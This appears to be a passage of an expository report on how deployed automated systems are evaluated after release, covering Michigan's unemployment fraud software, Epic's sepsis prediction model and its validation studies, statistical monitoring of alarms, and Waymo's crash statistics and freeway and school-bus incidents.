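A federal lawsuit in 2015 and pressure from members of Congress led the agency to review its past decisions. In December 2016 it announced that it had checked 22,427 cases decided by the software alone and that 20,965 of them, or 93%, had not been fraud. By August 2017 it had reviewed the whole period and overturned 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 accusations were false.

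The agency was reviewing its own work and had no motive to exaggerate its mistakes, so the 85% is unlikely to be too high. The 44% is nearly as troubling, because a person had supposedly checked those cases.

The agency could have discovered this by reviewing a sample of cases. If staff had drawn 400 of the software's findings at random in the first few months, and 85% had been wrong, they would have put the error rate between about 81% and 89%, far more than any plausible disagreement between reviewers could explain. The review would have taken a few people a few weeks, and the agency could have stopped the system more than a year before the state did.

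By August 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million it had wrongly taken, but some people had already gone bankrupt or lost their homes. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the people affected could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed that year to pay another $20 million to settle the case. The settlement covered roughly 3,000 people, a small fraction of those the state had falsely accused.

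## A hospital sepsis alarm measured against patients' outcomes

Checking a hospital alarm against patients' outcomes can be hard, as it was for the sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals. It should still be easier than checking the software at Michigan's unemployment agency, because a hospital records what happens to every patient, while the agency had to reopen old files to learn how often its software was wrong.

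Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses.

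### How the alarm spread

Epic Systems makes the records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which reads a patient's electronic record every 15 minutes and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The first version of the model was a statistical formula that gave each item in the record a fixed weight.

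Researchers usually rate such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.0.

Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on the company's own tests at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although Epic had not published a validation study, as Habib (2021) pointed out in an editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Hospitals often introduce tools like this without first testing them on their own patients.

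### The outside check in 2021

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2021. They compared the tool's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays.

The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

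Many of the correct alarms also gave staff no new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Counting false alarms, about one alarm in 38 was for a patient whose treatment was late. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients whom the model missed still got timely antibiotics. That leaves about 680 patients with neither an alarm nor timely treatment.

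Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a doctor intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with wide variation between hospitals.

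### Scores that follow the doctor

A sepsis alarm can be correct and still useless if it sounds after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the original model's accuracy came from such alarms, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria.

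| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than guessing. One reason is that its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. Another is that it had less data early on. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when the first of these treatments or tests was requested, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also did worse before doctors acted, but it only fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

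The strictest evaluation may be slightly unfair, because a doctor who orders a lactate test has not necessarily recognised sepsis. But the alarm reached only 0.55 even when the evaluation included scores from after such tests were ordered, as long as they came before the first antibiotics or fluids.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

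| | Epic's figures | Outside figures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021 |
| Revised model, AUROC | 0.83–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |
| Revised model, correct alarms when it catches 60% of cases | 14–20% | 13–26% at four health systems |

This time Epic's own figures held up, and the revised model beat the original at all four health systems. But 74% to 87% of its alarms were still false, depending on the health system. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or far too few.

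The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score reliably that early without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the revised model's measured accuracy depends on which scores researchers count. The usual method counts only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, which gave an AUROC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alarms correct. When the researchers counted every score separately, the figures fell to 0.62 and 4%. A nurse has to respond to the current score without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest.

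By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the patient's record afterwards. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They scored the revised model against each definition, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms.

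| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Official ratings of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients most accurately under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false by that definition. This is partly because fewer than half as many cases meet SEP-1 as meet Sepsis-3.

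All three definitions use information that arrives late. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time, plus signs of organ damage. A hospital therefore can't label the case when the alarm sounds, and billing codes arrive even later.

Sepsis-3 also depends on what doctors did. If the alarm correctly flags a patient whom doctors never treat, the record contains no antibiotics, and the doctors' mistake counts as a false alarm.

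The official starting time can be too late as well. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 starting time. A warning 3.4 hours before that time might come after many of them already wanted to treat the patient. Eight cases are a small sample, though, and clinicians may decide faster on paper than on a busy ward.

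### Alarms that change the outcome

Suppose the alarm flags 100 patients, 12 of whom will develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alarm and prevent sepsis in six of the 12. The share of alarms recorded as correct then falls from 12% to 6%, even though the alarm helped prevent those six cases.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this problem with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alarms raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alarms was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted this measurement might switch off a model that was saving lives.

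An alarm can also make its own prediction look correct. When a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, those orders meet half of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the patient is then recorded as having sepsis.

Wong and colleagues looked for this effect in their 2026 study by comparing how often patients had sepsis before and after the revised model was introduced, and found no significant change. That is reassuring but incomplete, since prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel out. The hospitals had also used the original model's alarms before, so those alarms had already influenced the earlier rate. While the revised model was sending the alarms, the original ran unseen in the background, so any extra diagnoses would have favoured the revised model in the comparison between the two.

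### Partial remedies

In silent running, software scores live patients and stores the results without showing them to staff, so its alarms can't affect treatment or the outcomes used to judge them. Mass General Brigham ran the revised model this way from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. About 21% of visits reached a score of 9, the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms under the Sepsis-3 definition. At that threshold, the model would have flagged roughly 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, with one true case for every 8.7 patients checked.

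*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) also lists silent trials among the checks for health products close to release. But a silent trial can't show whether staff will respond to the alarm or whether patients will benefit.

A hospital can find that out by randomly choosing which patients get the alarm. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, mention a small randomised trial of Epic's score at one centre, where patients in the alarm group spent more days alive and out of hospital. They add that nobody had yet shown this more widely. Once staff rely on an alarm, withholding it from some patients becomes hard to justify. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by switching the alarm on in one ward after another, in random order, and using the wards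 still waiting as the comparison.

Without a comparison group, a study has to estimate how patients would have fared without the alarm. Boussina and colleagues studied a different alarm, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in San Diego. After its introduction, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, down from 10.3% before. A statistical forecast put the expected rate at 11.4%, so the researchers reported a reduction of 1.9 percentage points. More than half of that reduction comes from the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. A randomised trial wouldn't have needed the forecast, though it may be right, since it allowed for season and how ill patients were.

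Death rates can also fall because doctors diagnose more people. If 15 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and an alarm leads doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with milder cases who all survive, the death rate drops from 15% to 10% even though the alarm saved no one. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study of Epic's model that found 44% lower odds of death.

Researchers can also count only scores from before treatment began, as Kamran and colleagues did. When Dutta and colleagues did this for the revised model, stopping at cultures or antibiotics made little difference. Stopping at the first lactate test reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still much better than guessing. This method excludes alarms that came after the doctor had already acted, but it still doesn't count the cases that an alarm prevented.

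Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases early treatment prevented and counting those alarms as correct. If 40 of 500 alarms look correct and treatment prevented another 20 cases, the true share of correct alarms is 60 in 500, or 12%. The estimate requires good evidence on how well the treatment works for patients like these. The method so far handles only models that make one prediction per patient, while Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

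Patients who never triggered an alarm are easier to study. If the model influences doctors only through its alarms, it can't have changed what happened to these patients, so the hospital can directly count the sepsis cases the model missed.

### A control chart for alarms

After launch, a hospital can plot the share of correct alarms each month on a control chart, a graph with limits that show how much chance variation to expect. The usual limits lie three standard errors above and below the normal level. With 500 alarms a month and 12% normally correct, the lower limit is

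0.12 − 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.076

or about 7.6%. The hospital expects 60 correct alarms and investigates if it gets 38 or fewer. If nothing has changed, that happens by chance in roughly one month in a thousand. The calculation treats alarms as independent, so the hospital should count only one per patient.

Limits this wide rarely waste anyone's time, but they are slow to reveal a modest decline.

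| True share of correct alarms | Chance of a breach in any month | Average wait for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25 months |
| 8% | 41% | 2 to 3 months |
| 6% | 94% | 1 month |

A cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting declines sooner than the ordinary chart by adding up the monthly shortfalls. Each month the hospital subtracts the number of correct alarms from 55, which is halfway between the 60 it expects and the 50 it would get if 10% of alarms were correct. It adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero, and investigates when the total reaches 29. If the true share of correct alarms drops to 10%, the total grows by about five a month and reaches 29 after about six months. False signals are about as rare as on the ordinary chart.

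A breach is strong evidence that something has changed, but the model may be working as before and sepsis may have become less common. The complaint formula in the first section gives the share of alarms that are correct if *e* is the share of patients with sepsis, *c* the share of those patients whom the model flags, and *f* the share of other patients whom it flags. With the 2021 Michigan figures of 6.6%, 33% and 17%, 12% of alarms are correct. If only 4% of patients had sepsis, the share would be 7.5%, just below the limit, though the model would be no worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Earlier treatment, a new definition of sepsis or a change in how staff record diagnoses could have the same effect.

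Staff therefore need to check how common sepsis was that month, then read a sample of records. The model can also get worse without a breach, because the chart shows only the share of alarms that were correct. If the model stopped flagging half of all sepsis cases, it could stay within the limits as long as its false alarms also fell. A second chart of missed cases would show this decline.

The monthly figure also comes late, because the hospital can't complete January's until the last of January's patients have their diagnoses. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the median stay for a patient with sepsis ranged from 6 to 11 days across health systems.

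### Drift in the inputs

A hospital can get an earlier warning by monitoring the data going into the model. Without waiting for a diagnosis, software can check every day whether the average temperature reading has shifted or a laboratory test has disappeared from the records.

Researchers tested one sepsis algorithm on intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) reports that the algorithm's AUROC was 0.73 at first but had fallen below 0.60 by the end of 2015. The hospital had changed its system of diagnosis codes, which the algorithm used as inputs. A daily check of the inputs would have detected the unfamiliar codes as soon as they appeared.

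But a change in inputs often does no harm. A hospital that opens a maternity ward will see younger patients with different readings, but the model may remain just as accurate for everyone else. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look normal. If more patients have had a pneumonia vaccine, the same fever and fast pulse may carry less risk of sepsis than the model predicts. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, warns that indirect monitoring may miss the drift that matters to patients. An input alert is best used to prompt a doctor to review some recent cases.

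### Hospitals that monitor their models

Few hospitals have published results from continuous monitoring. Mass General Brigham came close during its silent trial, when Dutta and colleagues calculated the revised model's accuracy every week for about 24 weeks and found no drift.

With about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, a weekly AUROC of 0.89 would vary by nearly 0.03 in either direction by chance, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. Six months is also short compared with the several years over which the Boston algorithm deteriorated. Because staff never saw the scores, the trial didn't test the hardest part of monitoring, which begins when alarms start to influence treatment. The study doesn't report how much staff time the weekly checks took.

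Vanderbilt University's medical centre has built a permanent system called VAMOS, which displays the accuracy, fairness and drift of its AI tools. Vanderbilt's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how the team interviewed staff, built a working version, then interviewed eight more people to improve it. The paper covers the system's design, so it doesn't show whether VAMOS has caught a failing model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, other health systems, including Mass General Brigham, are joining a network to share the software and what they learn from it.

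The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who knows the patients, a data scientist who can interpret the figures and an IT specialist who keeps the system running. Most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor their models comprehensively. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

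### What nurses' complaints revealed

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the sepsis alarm because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked whether alerts had increased. Their paper, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), compares the number of alerts at those hospitals, including Michigan's, in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the third week after it.

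The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The nurses were right about the burden, and their complaints led to action within weeks, long before a journal published these figures.

The complaints could not show whether the alerts had become less accurate, and the researchers didn't measure this. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. More of them may have needed attention, and even correct alarms can overwhelm a ward that is short of staff.

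The complaints also did not reveal the model's most serious fault. Its scores from 2018 and 2019 had already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, but a missed case produced no alarm for nurses to complain about. Finding those cases required comparing the scores with the diagnoses of all patients.

The San Diego hospitals collected more useful feedback by asking nurses to respond to every COMPOSER alert. Nurses could answer, for example, that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They closed only about 6% of alerts without answering, whereas doctors in San Francisco commented on fewer than 1% of visits with their AI scribe. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month, which probably made answering easier. The answers record what nurses thought at the time, so the hospitals still have to compare them with what happened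 to the patients.

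## Driverless cars and the measurement of crashes per mile

A car crash is easier to count than a case of sepsis, because it happens at a known moment and nobody has to infer it from a doctor's orders. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes. Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

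Waymo's figure and the DMV's action don't contradict each other, because the figure covers crashes on ordinary streets, while the DMV acted on cars that drove into freeway construction zones without hitting anyone.

### Why test driving can't rule out rare harms

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a tester asks which rate would produce that record only 5% of the time:

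e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *Fn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *F* ≈ 3/*n*

If driverless cars travel *n* miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on their crash rate is about 3/*n* per mile. At that confidence level, a million crash-free miles rule out rates above three per million miles but provide little evidence about lower rates.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a developer needs

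*n* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Its cars had killed nobody, but by the 3/*n* rule that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that no one dies during the test. If one person dies, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Estimating a safer car's death rate to the same precision would take even more miles, because deaths would be less frequent.

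Injuries are much easier to study. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires only about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

The rule also assumes that the car doesn't change. A developer who rewrites the software after 200 million miles has good evidence about the old version, but needs other evidence to show whether the new one is at least as safe.

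### What developers do before release

Developers have long tested cars on public roads with a trained operator ready to take over. When the operator takes over, engineers can work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so engineers learn more from each mile this way. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes Waymo's expansion as a series of steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

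Simulation lets developers test driving software in dangerous situations that rarely come up on the road, where human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But reconstructions of human crashes can't show what happens when a driverless car does something no person would do, such as stopping dead in a freeway lane.

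Before each release, Waymo also assesses the software against a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company lists the possible hazards, sets criteria for each and checks whether the results meet them. A safety case suits a claim that miles alone can't prove, but it depends on people listing each hazard and testing it realistically. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving, and its cars were entering freeway construction zones by the following spring.

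Waymo cites a later RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting for much safer ones, and found that earlier release prevented more harm. The reasoning is the same as in the first section, where delay also led to errors. But this argument for earlier release assumes that the cars are already slightly safer than human drivers, and nobody can establish that for deaths by test driving before release.

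### Waymo's crash record

Monitoring outcomes after release can provide evidence that testing can't, if the company counts them. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes through June 2026, over 271.3 million miles, with the number it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published, so they may be off by one or two.

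| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

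By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 183 crashes are enough to estimate the injury rate to within about 15%, so chance can't explain a gap this wide. Almost half of those crashes were rear-end collisions, where the improvement is smallest, probably because a driverless car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The crash counts come from reports required by a federal rule. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and classifies each one by the worst injury to anyone involved, whether or not that person was in its car.

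Human drivers generally have to report injury crashes to the police, but about 32% go unreported, so Waymo raises the police-reported rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag and serious-injury figures are not corrected this way, and they show reductions at least as large.

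Crash rates can also mislead when they count different things. Waymo's figure counts each of its vehicles that crashes, but a collision between two ordinary cars is one crash involving two drivers. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by all the miles people drive makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The comparison with human drivers also depends on where the cars drive. The human injury rate, weighted for where Waymo drives, is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, so most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles comes from the human rates. Waymo therefore uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas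 where its cars drive most.

Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data include only annual averages.

Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as the reduction in injuries. This suggests that the cars don't look safe merely because they are often empty between rides, with no driver to hurt.

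### Outcomes that are still too rare to judge

Waymo doesn't yet report deaths as a separate category, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a car exactly as dangerous as they are would have about a 5% chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be only just enough evidence that the car was safer.

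Serious injuries and deaths together are common enough for an overall comparison. A count of three such crashes is consistent with a true average of up to about nine, which is still far below 58. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without a crash of this kind. But the upper limit on its rate there is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

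Waymo's crash rates exclude freeways, where it has driven few miles. It plans to report freeway crashes separately when it has enough miles. That may take a while, since human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, and rarer events take more miles to measure.

### Outside checks and objections

The most useful independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. IIHS researchers took the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates and many incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, because companies had logged events as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way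 into a parking lot.

Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the period and method differed.

The results agree less closely for individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's 90% reduction for San Francisco covers injury crashes over a longer period and uses a baseline weighted towards the riskier parts of the city, so both San Francisco figures can be correct.

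Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, raises several objections to the IIHS comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes do less harm. Waymo's weighting by area only partly corrects for this, because a district can contain both quiet lanes and fast main roads. Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark. They may see worse at night or may just drive more then, and we would need the mileage for each hour to tell which.

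The average human driver is also a low bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Whether the average is a fair benchmark depends on the decision. A city estimating how robotaxis would change its casualty figures needs the average, because those drivers are on its roads. A sober passenger deciding whether to drive home or order a Waymo needs a comparison with sober drivers, and no one has a good count of the miles that sober people drive. Insurance claims offer a partial substitute. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models, which are safer than older cars.

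Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the record by release would leave too little data in each part. Both points are right, so no one can use the 82% figure to certify any particular update.

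The rarer a type of crash is, the longer it takes to detect that an update has made it more frequent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. That is over 3 million miles a week, with about two injury crashes a week at the usual rate. If an update doubled that rate, a control chart like those hospitals can use for alarms would need about four weeks of crash data to reveal the change. If the update doubled only the rate of serious injuries, the chart would need nearly five years of data.

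The same article covers 78 Waymo crashes from that period that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 12 involved a stopped Waymo struck from another direction. Waymo wrote the reports these accounts come from, which is a reason for some caution, but a rear-end collision at a red light is hard to misrepresent.

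One crash in the set shows why the counting rules matter. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Waymo filed a report, but its comparison with human drivers excludes freeway driving and crashes in which nothing touched its car.

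Excluding crashes in which the driverless car wasn't touched is reasonable, because police records also don't count a human driver whose car wasn't touched. But the two kinds of driver may fail in different ways. If driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, and so cause more crashes among other vehicles, the comparison will omit more crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers.

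### What made the comparison possible

Few of the systems in the earlier cases could produce figures like these. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven because each one logs its miles. The law requires it to report crashes, so the crash count doesn't depend on who chooses to complain. A deployed airbag or an injured cyclist is hard to hide and fairly easy to agree about, unlike a missing sentence in a clinical note. Governments have also recorded crashes and mileage for human drivers for decades, which provides a baseline that Waymo didn't create.

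Crash counts are much less useful without mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, and 10 involving cars from a third, Zoox. They couldn't compute a rate for either, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Ten crashes might mean that Zoox was very safe or that it hardly drove. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so it could stop doing so.

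*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* calls it a common mistake to judge released AI systems by compliance data. NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects and order recalls, and they serve that purpose well. They are misleading as a way to rank companies, because a larger fleet on harder roads can produce more reports even if its cars are better. California's older reports of "disengagements", the occasions when a test car's automation gave up control or its operator took over, had the same weakness, since a company could lower its count by choosing easier routes.

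The article proposes that organisations start from the claim they want to make and then work out what data would support it. It also notes that the operator has both the most complete data and the strongest interest in the result, as Waymo does. Excluding operators would leave outsiders with nothing to analyse, so the practical remedy is for operators to publish enough for others to repeat the work. Waymo offers its mileage, crash list and human baselines for download, and IIHS reached a similar injury figure through its own analysis.

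### What the averages leave out

A driverless car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds a few miles, but no crashes, to the crashes-per-mile calculation.

*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 occasions on which Waymos broke the law around school buses. In one, the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo's published rate implies about 11 injury crashes of all kinds in Austin over its whole record there to June 2026, fewer than the district's count of this one fault.

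NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025. Waymo updated the software on all its cars by November and filed a recall in December. (A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and a formal notice to the regulator.) But most of the incidents NHTSA knows of came after the update. In November 2026 the agency opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

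An absence of citations is encouraging, but a violation is cited only if someone is there to cite it. A better measure would be violations per stopped school bus the cars meet. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and 19 violations could be a poor record if the cars had met 200 buses or a good one if they had met 20,000.

In April and May 2026, several Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). One rider, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police behind it (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

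On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, another tried to get past highway patrol cars in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that patrol cars do this by weaving slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. A driver's video of the car's attempt spread widely on social media.

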